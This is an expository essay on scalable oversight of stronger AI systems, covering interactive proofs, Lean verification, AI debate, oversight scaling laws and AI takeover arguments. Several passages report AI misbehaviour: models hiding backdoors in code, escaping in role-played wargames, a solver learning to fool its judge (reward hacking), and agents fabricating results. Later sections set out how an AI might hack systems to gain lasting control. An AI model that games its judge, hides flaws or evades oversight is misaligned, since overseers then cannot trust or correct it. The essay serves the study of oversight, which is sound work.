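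In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power and a source of random numbers questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Her choices are random, so extra intelligence doesn't help the prover guess them.

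The *sum-check protocol*, which Fortnow and three colleagues devised around 1990, uses random choices to check enormous sums. As a tiny example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 over the four combinations of x and y in which each is 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y, leaves x open and sends the result, 4X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim.
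2. She picks a random number, 5. Since 4 × 5 = 20, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is 5 + 10Y. She puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20.
4. She picks another random number, 7, and the formula gives 75. She works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 herself, also gets 75, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 10. The true formula, 4X, adds up to only 4, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 10X. At X = 5 this gives 50 instead of 20, so the prover has to send another false formula, perhaps 5 + 40Y. At Y = 7 that gives 285, or 91 modulo 97, which doesn't match the 75 the verifier computes herself, so she rejects the claim. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one of the 97 numbers she might pick. The prover has two chances of such a match, so a false claim passes at most 2 times in 97, or about 2% of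 the time.

The order matters because a prover that knew the 5 in advance could have sent 68 + 68X, which adds up to the false total of 10 but gives the correct 20 at X = 5.

The protocol takes more work than adding four numbers directly, but with 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. To count the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, we turn each condition into a formula that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. For example, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these formulas is 1 for every solution and 0 for every other assignment, so the sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. With 400 conditions and a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰ in place of 97, a false count would pass less than once in 10²⁶ attempts.

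Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that these are exactly the problems on which a polynomial-time verifier can check a single all-powerful prover. They include all of NP and questions such as which player wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both play perfectly.

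This theorem holds however large the gap in ability between prover and verifier, but it has two practical limits. An honest prover may have to do an exponential amount of work before it has an answer to defend, so on the hardest questions there may be no AI that can act as the prover. And the verifier can only ask about an exactly stated computation.

### What a proof checker takes on trust

When a full proof exists, a computer can check all of it. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In 1998, Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said only that they were 99% certain, according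 to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. So Hales organised a computer check, which took until 2014.

Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program, the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI has written into a much longer proof in a minimal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks every step. If the elaborator gets a step wrong, the kernel rejects it, so mathematicians don't have to trust the elaborator's proofs or the AI's.

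They do have to trust the kernel, and in July 2026 it had a bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

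Programmers have written other kernels in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. One of these kernels, nanoda, didn't have the July bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains. Independent kernels are therefore better protection against accidents than against an adversary who has studied them all.

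*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed environment, runs it through several kernels and confirms that it uses only permitted axioms. The tool also compares the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that the prover had no part in writing.

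The Riemann proof passed these checks and more. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two of the kernels that accepted it have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda checked all 17 million lines in about 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, so the company's AI helped to check its own work, but dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same file. Alpöge said the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

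Few other AI proofs have had so much attention. About 45% of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on them. By then, three papers, none of which had Lean code, had been removed from OpenAI's release because of a sign error.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

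Even with a perfect kernel, people have to check the statement itself. If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem but forgets to require positive numbers, the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If someone adds a condition that no number satisfies, the statement becomes trivially true, and an AI can prove it in one line.

Lean's conventions can also lead to misstatements, because every function must have a value everywhere. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, for example, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta is infinite at 1, but Lean has to give it a finite value there, so the standard statement of the hypothesis explicitly excludes that point. Experts had vetted this one-line statement, which Alpöge didn't write. The risk of a misstatement is higher for a theorem whose definitions are new.

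*AI4SLT* (2026) reports three misstated goals in a Lean library about the theory of machine learning. All three passed several rounds of AI review before a person constructed counterexamples. The paper calls a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure, but the AI never finished proving these three. It kept leaving gaps in the proofs because a sound kernel doesn't accept a proof of something false. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, since nothing about its proof looks wrong.

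That nearly happened with the first Erdős problem that an AI was recognised as solving on its own. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some loosely worded. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of number 728 by Harmonic's AI system Aristotle. The proof was valid, but it settled one reading of a vague question, and nobody was sure Erdős had intended that reading. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people on the problem's forum agreed on the intended version, and how AI then extended the argument to cover it.

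Google DeepMind graded 200 of its AI's proposed solutions to Erdős problems and found only 13, or 6.5%, "meaningfully correct". Another 50 were technically valid but answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the 6.5% figure and presents Lean proofs as the remedy. Requiring such proofs would have ruled out the 137 solutions whose mathematics was wrong, but perhaps not the 50 that answered the wrong question.

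Sometimes the error is in the original question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, gives the example of Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a formula produces infinitely many numbers not divisible by certain high powers. Several attempts to state it formally showed that the original question had left out necessary conditions. The collection's maintainers regularly have AI systems try to prove its statements, since a suspiciously easy proof can reveal a misstatement.

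Formal proofs can also reveal errors that people missed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised. The mathematicians later noticed a gap in the draft and couldn't understand how the formal version had passed. When they translated the formal proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

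### Letting two AIs argue

Nobody can state formally what makes a large change to a program acceptable, so a proof checker can't approve one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate such questions in front of a human judge. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, as with interactive proofs. The opposing debater looks for the weak point in an argument, so the judge doesn't need random numbers or a question that can be turned into algebra.

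*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a code change and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

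The method breaks down if nobody can find the weak point. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The debater splits the numbers up to the product's square root into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the product isn't prime, so the opponent knows that one of the ten assertions is false, but would have to factor the product to find out which. If the opponent guesses, it will usually challenge a true assertion and lose. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose on its own in debate experiments.

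In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, one AI, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way until they reach a question that a person can judge.

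Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. But if all ten claims are true and the prover can determine this, the same bet gains 0.1 every time, and the estimator is penalized for giving probabilities that are too low.

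Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) when each argument has q parts. The factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so each argument can have only a few parts.

The honest prover also needs a *stable* argument, one in which small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ, here 4, which limits how much doubts can grow from one level to the next. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels.

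For a mathematical proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, this reward gets very small. Splitting a million-step proof in half 20 times gives ρ = 2 and a guaranteed reward of about one in two million, which is too small to train an AI with. The protocol also rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Debate is therefore better suited to questions with a lot of overlapping evidence than to long chains of deduction, which a proof checker should handle.

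The whole theorem depends on the person answering the small questions at the end correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result fail. Three researchers, who are now among its authors, found the error and fixed it.

### Is checking easier in real work?

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, so people could supervise AIs on research that people couldn't have done themselves. His examples include judging sports, smartphones, employees and academic papers. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

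Much of that agreement could be due to chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because they may have missed the same flaws.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, thinks the principle owes much of its appeal to a selection effect. Solutions to NP problems are easy to check because NP is defined that way. Elsewhere, checking can be harder than generating. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Turing proved that no general method can check whether any given program stops. Wentworth also argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

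Christiano replied that authors would be just as frightened if their own errors carried the same penalty. He also argued that if a judge asks for a program that stops and receives one she can't follow, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as a simple solution exists, though it means turning down good work she can't understand.

A program that looks simple but hides a trap is harder to check. Leike concedes that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate, and that rewriting code that is too dangerous to run may be easier than finding what is wrong with it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he proposes having a second AI point out possible bugs, because judging a suspected bug is much easier than finding it. Christiano has looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and says that laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly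 quickly once someone points them out. Wentworth replies that we would rarely notice the tricks that defeat this method, so not having seen them is weak evidence that they don't exist. He also considers juries very unreliable, even though lawyers on both sides point out flaws to them.

Christiano's point about demonstrations is the optimists' strongest, at least for software. Someone who finds a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into a test system, so the judge doesn't have to follow the reasoning. But this only helps if the second AI finds the flaw, and the prime-number example shows that it may not, even when it knows there is one.

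### A program, a molecule and a bridge

Whether a judge can rely on a check also depends on how much of what she wants she can write down.

| | What can be stated exactly | What has to be tried | What the specification may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The right output for every input | Speed on real machines | Attacks through other software |
| Molecule | The shape, and how tightly it should bind | Whether it binds, and what it does in patients | Harm that nobody thought to test for |
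| Bridge | Loads, strengths and safety margins | The ground, the wind and the workmanship | How people behave on it |

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly check whether it works. That quick check covers only what users see. Firefox, for example, worked well for its users while it contained hundreds of serious vulnerabilities.

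A proof can cover more than a user can see, but only what is in its specification. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so people needed ordinary tests to check that the translated program compresses files. In April 2026 a researcher fed it malformed files and found two bugs, neither of which made the theorem false. One was in the part that reads archives, which the specification didn't cover. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which a 156-byte file could trigger.

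A specification for a molecule can at best describe the first steps towards what people want. A chemist can state the binding strength she needs and measure it within days, but nobody can write down everything that "safe" should mean in a human body. Makers of the sedative thalidomide sold it from 1957 without testing its effects in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Trials can miss even the harms that researchers look for. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial with 3,000 patients will include no case. Buyers can check even less. Leike mentions food supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. Customers would need a laboratory to find out.

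Bridges have detailed design codes based on long experience of what makes them fail. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000, was strong enough for its crowds, but it closed after two days because it swayed from side to side. When the deck moved slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed it further. The codes of the time didn't cover this effect. Engineers found that the swaying began abruptly once about 160 people were walking on one section, so a test with 100 people would have shown nothing wrong. They added dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

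Nobody hid these problems on purpose. An AI trying to make a design fail could search for conditions that both the codes and the tests miss, and a judge who understood the design less well than the AI might never think of them. She can protect herself by accepting only familiar parts, generous safety margins and designs that people can follow, but she would then have to reject the unfamiliar designs, where a much stronger designer has the most to offer.

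## How does the success of oversight change as the gap grows?

A judge without a reliable check has to notice the flaws in a stronger system's work herself, so her chance of success depends on how much stronger the system is. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model this as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get something past it. They give each side a rating for the game and use the Elo formula to predict how often the overseer wins.

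### Skill that rises and then levels off

Their main assumption is about how skill at a particular task, s, depends on general ability, g:

- s = s₁ when g is below a threshold g₁
- s = s₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- s = s₂ when g is above g₂

A player whose general ability is below g₁ can't do the task at all, as a toddler can't play chess, and a little more ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task. Above g₂, further ability adds no more skill.

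Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game. Two players take turns to count upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers had language models write programs that played the game against each other. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The weakest models all did about equally badly. Above that level, results improved with general ability until the models found the winning strategy, then levelled off. A few of the weaker models didn't fit this pattern well.

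To see how saturation affects oversight, suppose an overseer and a system start out equal, and then only the system improves. Each point of general ability the system gains adds one point of skill at getting past the overseer, until the task saturates.

| System's lead in general ability | Overseer's chance if the task saturates 100 points above her | Overseer's chance without saturation |
|---|---|---|
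| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 400 | 36% | 9% |
| 800 | 36% | 1% |
| 1,200 | 36% | 0.1% |

If skill saturates, the overseer wins 36% of the time however strong the system becomes. If ten such overseers judged independently, at least one would catch the system in 99% of cases. If each had only a 0.1% chance, that figure would fall to 1%. With a shallower slope, where each point of ability adds only half a point of skill, an overseer facing a 400-point lead would win 24% of the time instead of 9%.

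Whether mathematics, software and design have ceilings, and where, matters for oversight because a much stronger system soon runs out of ways to outdo its overseer in a task with little headroom. In a large program or an unfamiliar molecule, it may keep finding subtler ways. But oversight depends on the ceiling on getting past the overseer, which can be much higher than the ceiling on the task itself. For example, a sorting program can be almost as fast as possible and still contain a hidden flaw.

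### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had language models play both sides of four games that resemble oversight. In the last column, the overseer can work in stages, which the next part explains.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side gained more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player has a secret hostile role | Overseer | 13.5% |
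| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is defending the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is the highest of the four games, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. Success in those games falls to almost nothing at a gap of around 1,000 points, according to the researchers' blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*.

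Backdoor code is the most worrying game, because ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger models were better at writing hidden flaws that worked, but reviewers caught working flaws about as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them. The attackers' advantage might therefore stop growing once every model can write a working flaw, though much stronger models might also learn to hide flaws better.

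The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap tested was 274 points, and the researchers extended straight lines beyond it, assuming that no task saturates. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of December 2026. The games were also simple. The programs were short, many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and the escapes took place only in a story. The researchers told the models to play the adversary, and the models' behavior may be a poor guide to that of a system with its own reasons to deceive. In debate, they assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but more advanced systems might cooperate against the judge.

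### Oversight in stages

People may be able to oversee the strongest system indirectly. A trusted overseer could check a slightly stronger system, which would then check a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every stage has to succeed, because a system that wrongly passes its check will then check the next one. The chance that the whole chain works is therefore the product of the chances at each stage.

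Splitting a large gap into stages makes each stage easier but adds more places to fail. Suppose both sides gain one point of skill for each point of ability, and let A be the overseer's advantage, in rating points, over a system of equal ability. With a total gap of Δ and n equal stages, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))ⁿ

For a gap of 800 points this gives:

| Overseer's advantage between equals | 1 stage | 2 stages | 4 stages | 8 stages |
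|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points (beats an equal 91% of the time) | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points (beats an equal 99% of the time) | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is best when the game is even between equals, because the weaker overseer then loses more than half the time at every stage. Extra stages help when the game favours the overseer, so designing favourable games matters more than adding stages.

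Even the best chain in the table fails 12% of the time. By comparison, US regulators want nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For a chain across 800 points to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the overseer would need an advantage of about 2,040 points, enough to lose to an equally capable opponent only about once in 126,000 games. The risk also grows with repeated use. If a developer ran the 88% chain for each new generation of AI, and any failure meant losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control would fall below half by the sixth generation.

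The researchers tested only single stages and multiplied the results, which assumes that failures are independent. They may not be independent in a real chain, because if each system helps train the next, a blind spot at one stage could carry over to all later ones.

### Later evidence from stronger models and human judges

Other studies have also found that a stronger system's mistakes are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models by having them check one another's answers to over 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Checkers missed more errors when a stronger model had made them, even though no model was trying to deceive anyone. A better checker didn't always help. When a strong model had written the answers, or the problems were very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a checker than a much smaller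 model.

Persuasion also makes oversight harder as the gap grows. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews experiments in which judges heard from a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

A critic that points out errors can help, but the results depend on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger AIs with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no real difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairings that didn't improve, the judge did its own checking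 in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, as the judge started summarising the critic's claims instead.

A wide gap didn't prevent success. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%, yet the critic improved the judge's score by 14 points. That is more encouraging than the 2025 debate figures. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and on these tasks a judge can test a specific objection.

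Debate modestly improves the accuracy of human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants started with a false belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance with two possible answers. A single adviser brought no improvement. Groups reached 65.3% when they voted and gave more weight to confident members.

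AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular beliefs judged debates about COVID-19 more accurately than human judges did (78.5% to 70.1%). So it isn't settled which kind of judge benefits more from debate. Carro and colleagues used the same debaters throughout, so their experiments can't show what happens to human judges as the gap grows.

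In AI training, the gap can grow during oversight. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model (the solver) on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker, unchanging model (the judge) approved its answers. The solver soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for answers they knew to be correct.

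When the researchers weakened the judge, the solver fooled it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the difference. They also had to limit the critic to at most 150 words, because otherwise the critic learned to fool the judge too. They warn that people overseeing a superhuman AI might face quite different failures, since the judge and solver in their experiments were similar models.

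These methods are still mostly experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### When the overseer doesn't have to keep up

The falling percentages don't apply to an overseer with a sound verifier because, in the model's terms, extra ability doesn't make a system any better at getting an invalid proof past a correct proof checker.

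An experiment with AI agents suggests that part of this advantage carries over to less mathematical work. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could tell when an agent had made up its results. As the agents grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ordinary AI judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% to 62–71%. The researchers also tried having the judge model extract simple facts and turn the user's request into exact rules, which a logic program then checked the facts against. If a traveller wants a hotel from the day her flight lands, for example, the program compares the two dates without using the agent's explanations. With this method, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for agents of every size.

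Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the agent's records or mistranslating the request, which a logic program can't correct. The test also took its correct answers from a majority vote of three other AI models, so it may have missed deceptions that fooled all three.

A trusted AI helper closer to the system's level can also take the overseer's place. But somebody has to establish that the helper is trustworthy, and unless people can do that directly, the problem of stages returns. The overseer also has to know when to disagree with the helper. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review which found that people have more trouble adding value when the AI alone already does better than they do.

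*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Without help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

When people could see the AI's suggested answers, they were more accurate on the questions it got right and less accurate on the ones it got wrong, where they scored 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop. The researchers also tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the best-scoring rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever source was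 better overall.

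## Would superiority in these domains give an AI power over people?

An overseer who misses a hidden flaw has failed one check. Whether she loses more depends on what the stronger system can do with the flaw and whether its technical skill gives it power, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes that other people would prevent if they could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think such superiority would give an AI power over people. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would win any conflict with humanity, and that we can know this without knowing how. A beginner playing against the chess engine Stockfish can predict that she will lose even though she can't predict its moves. They compare us with an Aztec soldier who sees a Spanish ship on the horizon and can't guess that the men on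 board carry guns.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in 2014, and put hacking and technology research on a list of six "superpowers" that an AI might develop. Applied to domains with little noise, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI far ahead of people at software, codebreaking or design can make tools that nobody else can match or foresee.
2. Those tools give it control over machines, money or materials.
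3. Gaining control this way doesn't require predicting elections, markets or wars better than people do.
4. So an AI could gain power over people even if noise keeps it from forecasting or persuading much better than they can.

To conclude that this power would lead to disaster, one must also assume that the AI, or whoever directs it, would use it against other people.

### From better tools to lasting control

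The claim about tools has the most evidence. GPT-6 Cyber found serious flaws in Firefox that experts and earlier models had missed, and the designers of DES kept a powerful method of attack secret for years. But another AI may be able to match a tool that no person can. Twice this autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same breakthrough in complexity theory on the same day. As long as several developers stay this close in ability, none of them has such tools to itself for long.

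Software can give control over physical things, though often only briefly. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran soon replaced them. In October 2026 cyberattacks knocked out refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Stolen money can also be hard to keep. In 2016 hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent orders to transfer $951 million. Banks handling the transfers grew suspicious, partly because of a misspelled name, and the thieves got away with only $81 million.

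An AI that wanted lasting control would have to stop people from disconnecting machines, reversing payments and cutting off its electricity. That is much harder than breaking in. If it attacked 1,000 systems, each with an independent 99.9% chance of keeping it out, it would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting into ten or more. The main danger is that systems don't fail independently. If all 1,000 run the same version of Linux, a single flaw could let the AI into all of them.

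The chess comparison also leaves out people's material advantage. A handicap can make up for a huge gap in skill, as when Joel Benjamin narrowly beat Leela when it played without a knight. People own the power stations, factories and armies, which is a far bigger advantage. But Leela usually won one-minute games even without its queen, so a large material advantage may not help people who have no time to use it.

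The Aztec comparison is also less one-sided than it looks, because the Spanish didn't win with guns alone. Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. An AI might also find human allies, but it would depend on them, at least until machines could do their work.

The claim that forecasting isn't necessary seems right for breaking in, because an intruder gets feedback within minutes and can try something else if an attack fails. Forecasting matters more for keeping control for years, which depends on how governments, companies and crowds react. An AI could make up for some of this uncertainty as engineers do, with wide safety margins and several backup plans. If it had prepared for all the likely responses, it wouldn't need to know which one people would choose.

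### When people have AI too

Barak and Edelman object that people would have the help of other AIs. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking and engineering, and they accept, for the sake of argument, that some AI will have long-term goals of its own. But they argue that such an AI could take over only if AIs *without* long-term goals were much weaker in several key domains. Otherwise, people could use AIs that do one limited task at a time, such as checking a program or designing a bridge, and have most of the same abilities.

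They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have superhuman engineering, so the all-AI firm's only distinct advantage is its strategist. They think superhuman strategy is worth little because of chaos.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan with a large advantage, while they would have to show that none exists. This objection is fair when the possible loss is catastrophic. But the AI would also have to recognise the plan in advance, and a plan that works only if people react in one particular way is too risky for anyone to rely on.

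In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. But a person who simply plays the program's moves still plays as well as the program. In a technical contest, people could therefore match a hostile AI if they had a friendly one of similar strength and followed its recommendations.

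Their safety therefore depends on access, trust and speed. The models that found the recent weaknesses in cryptography are unreleased, so most defenders can't use them. A friendly AI trained the same way as the hostile one might share its faults, and its users would face the overseer's problem again. And people who review every recommendation will act more slowly than an opponent that skips review, as the backlog of unrepaired software flaws already shows.

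Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that the danger lies in power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and not in intelligence. They argue that people became powerful through technology, with brains that have hardly changed since prehistory, and that an AI can likewise do only what its surroundings allow. They would limit its power with familiar engineering methods: few permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. They also expect companies to hold back because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

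Permissions work well against an AI that can't get around them, but hacking is a way to get access that nobody granted. The software meant to control AI agents has many flaws too. Google's researchers tracked over 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, and half of them were in frameworks for coordinating agents, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers have exploited only a handful so far. The commercial argument applies mainly to AI that is visibly unreliable, because a company has good reason to give more permissions to an AI that has worked well for a year.

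### Does intelligence run out of things to improve?

Even an AI with superhuman skill and no restrictions would need materials and machines. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that intelligence makes physical work less wasteful but can't replace it. Once trucks, furnaces and workers are operating at their limits, directing them more cleverly doesn't increase output.

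In their model, an economy's output Y depends on physical production P and intelligence production I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ is the importance of the physical part, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each needs the other, as a cook needs a kitchen. Kording and Marinescu's main case uses τ = 0.2 and ρ ≈ −⅔. They also try ρ = 0.25, which makes the inputs easier to substitute. If physical production stays fixed at 1, output grows like this:

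| Intelligence production | Output when ρ = −⅔ | Output when ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Without limit | 11.2 | No ceiling |

In the main case, a tenfold increase in intelligence would raise output by only 5% in an economy that already has 1,000 units of it, while doubling physical production would raise output by 93%.

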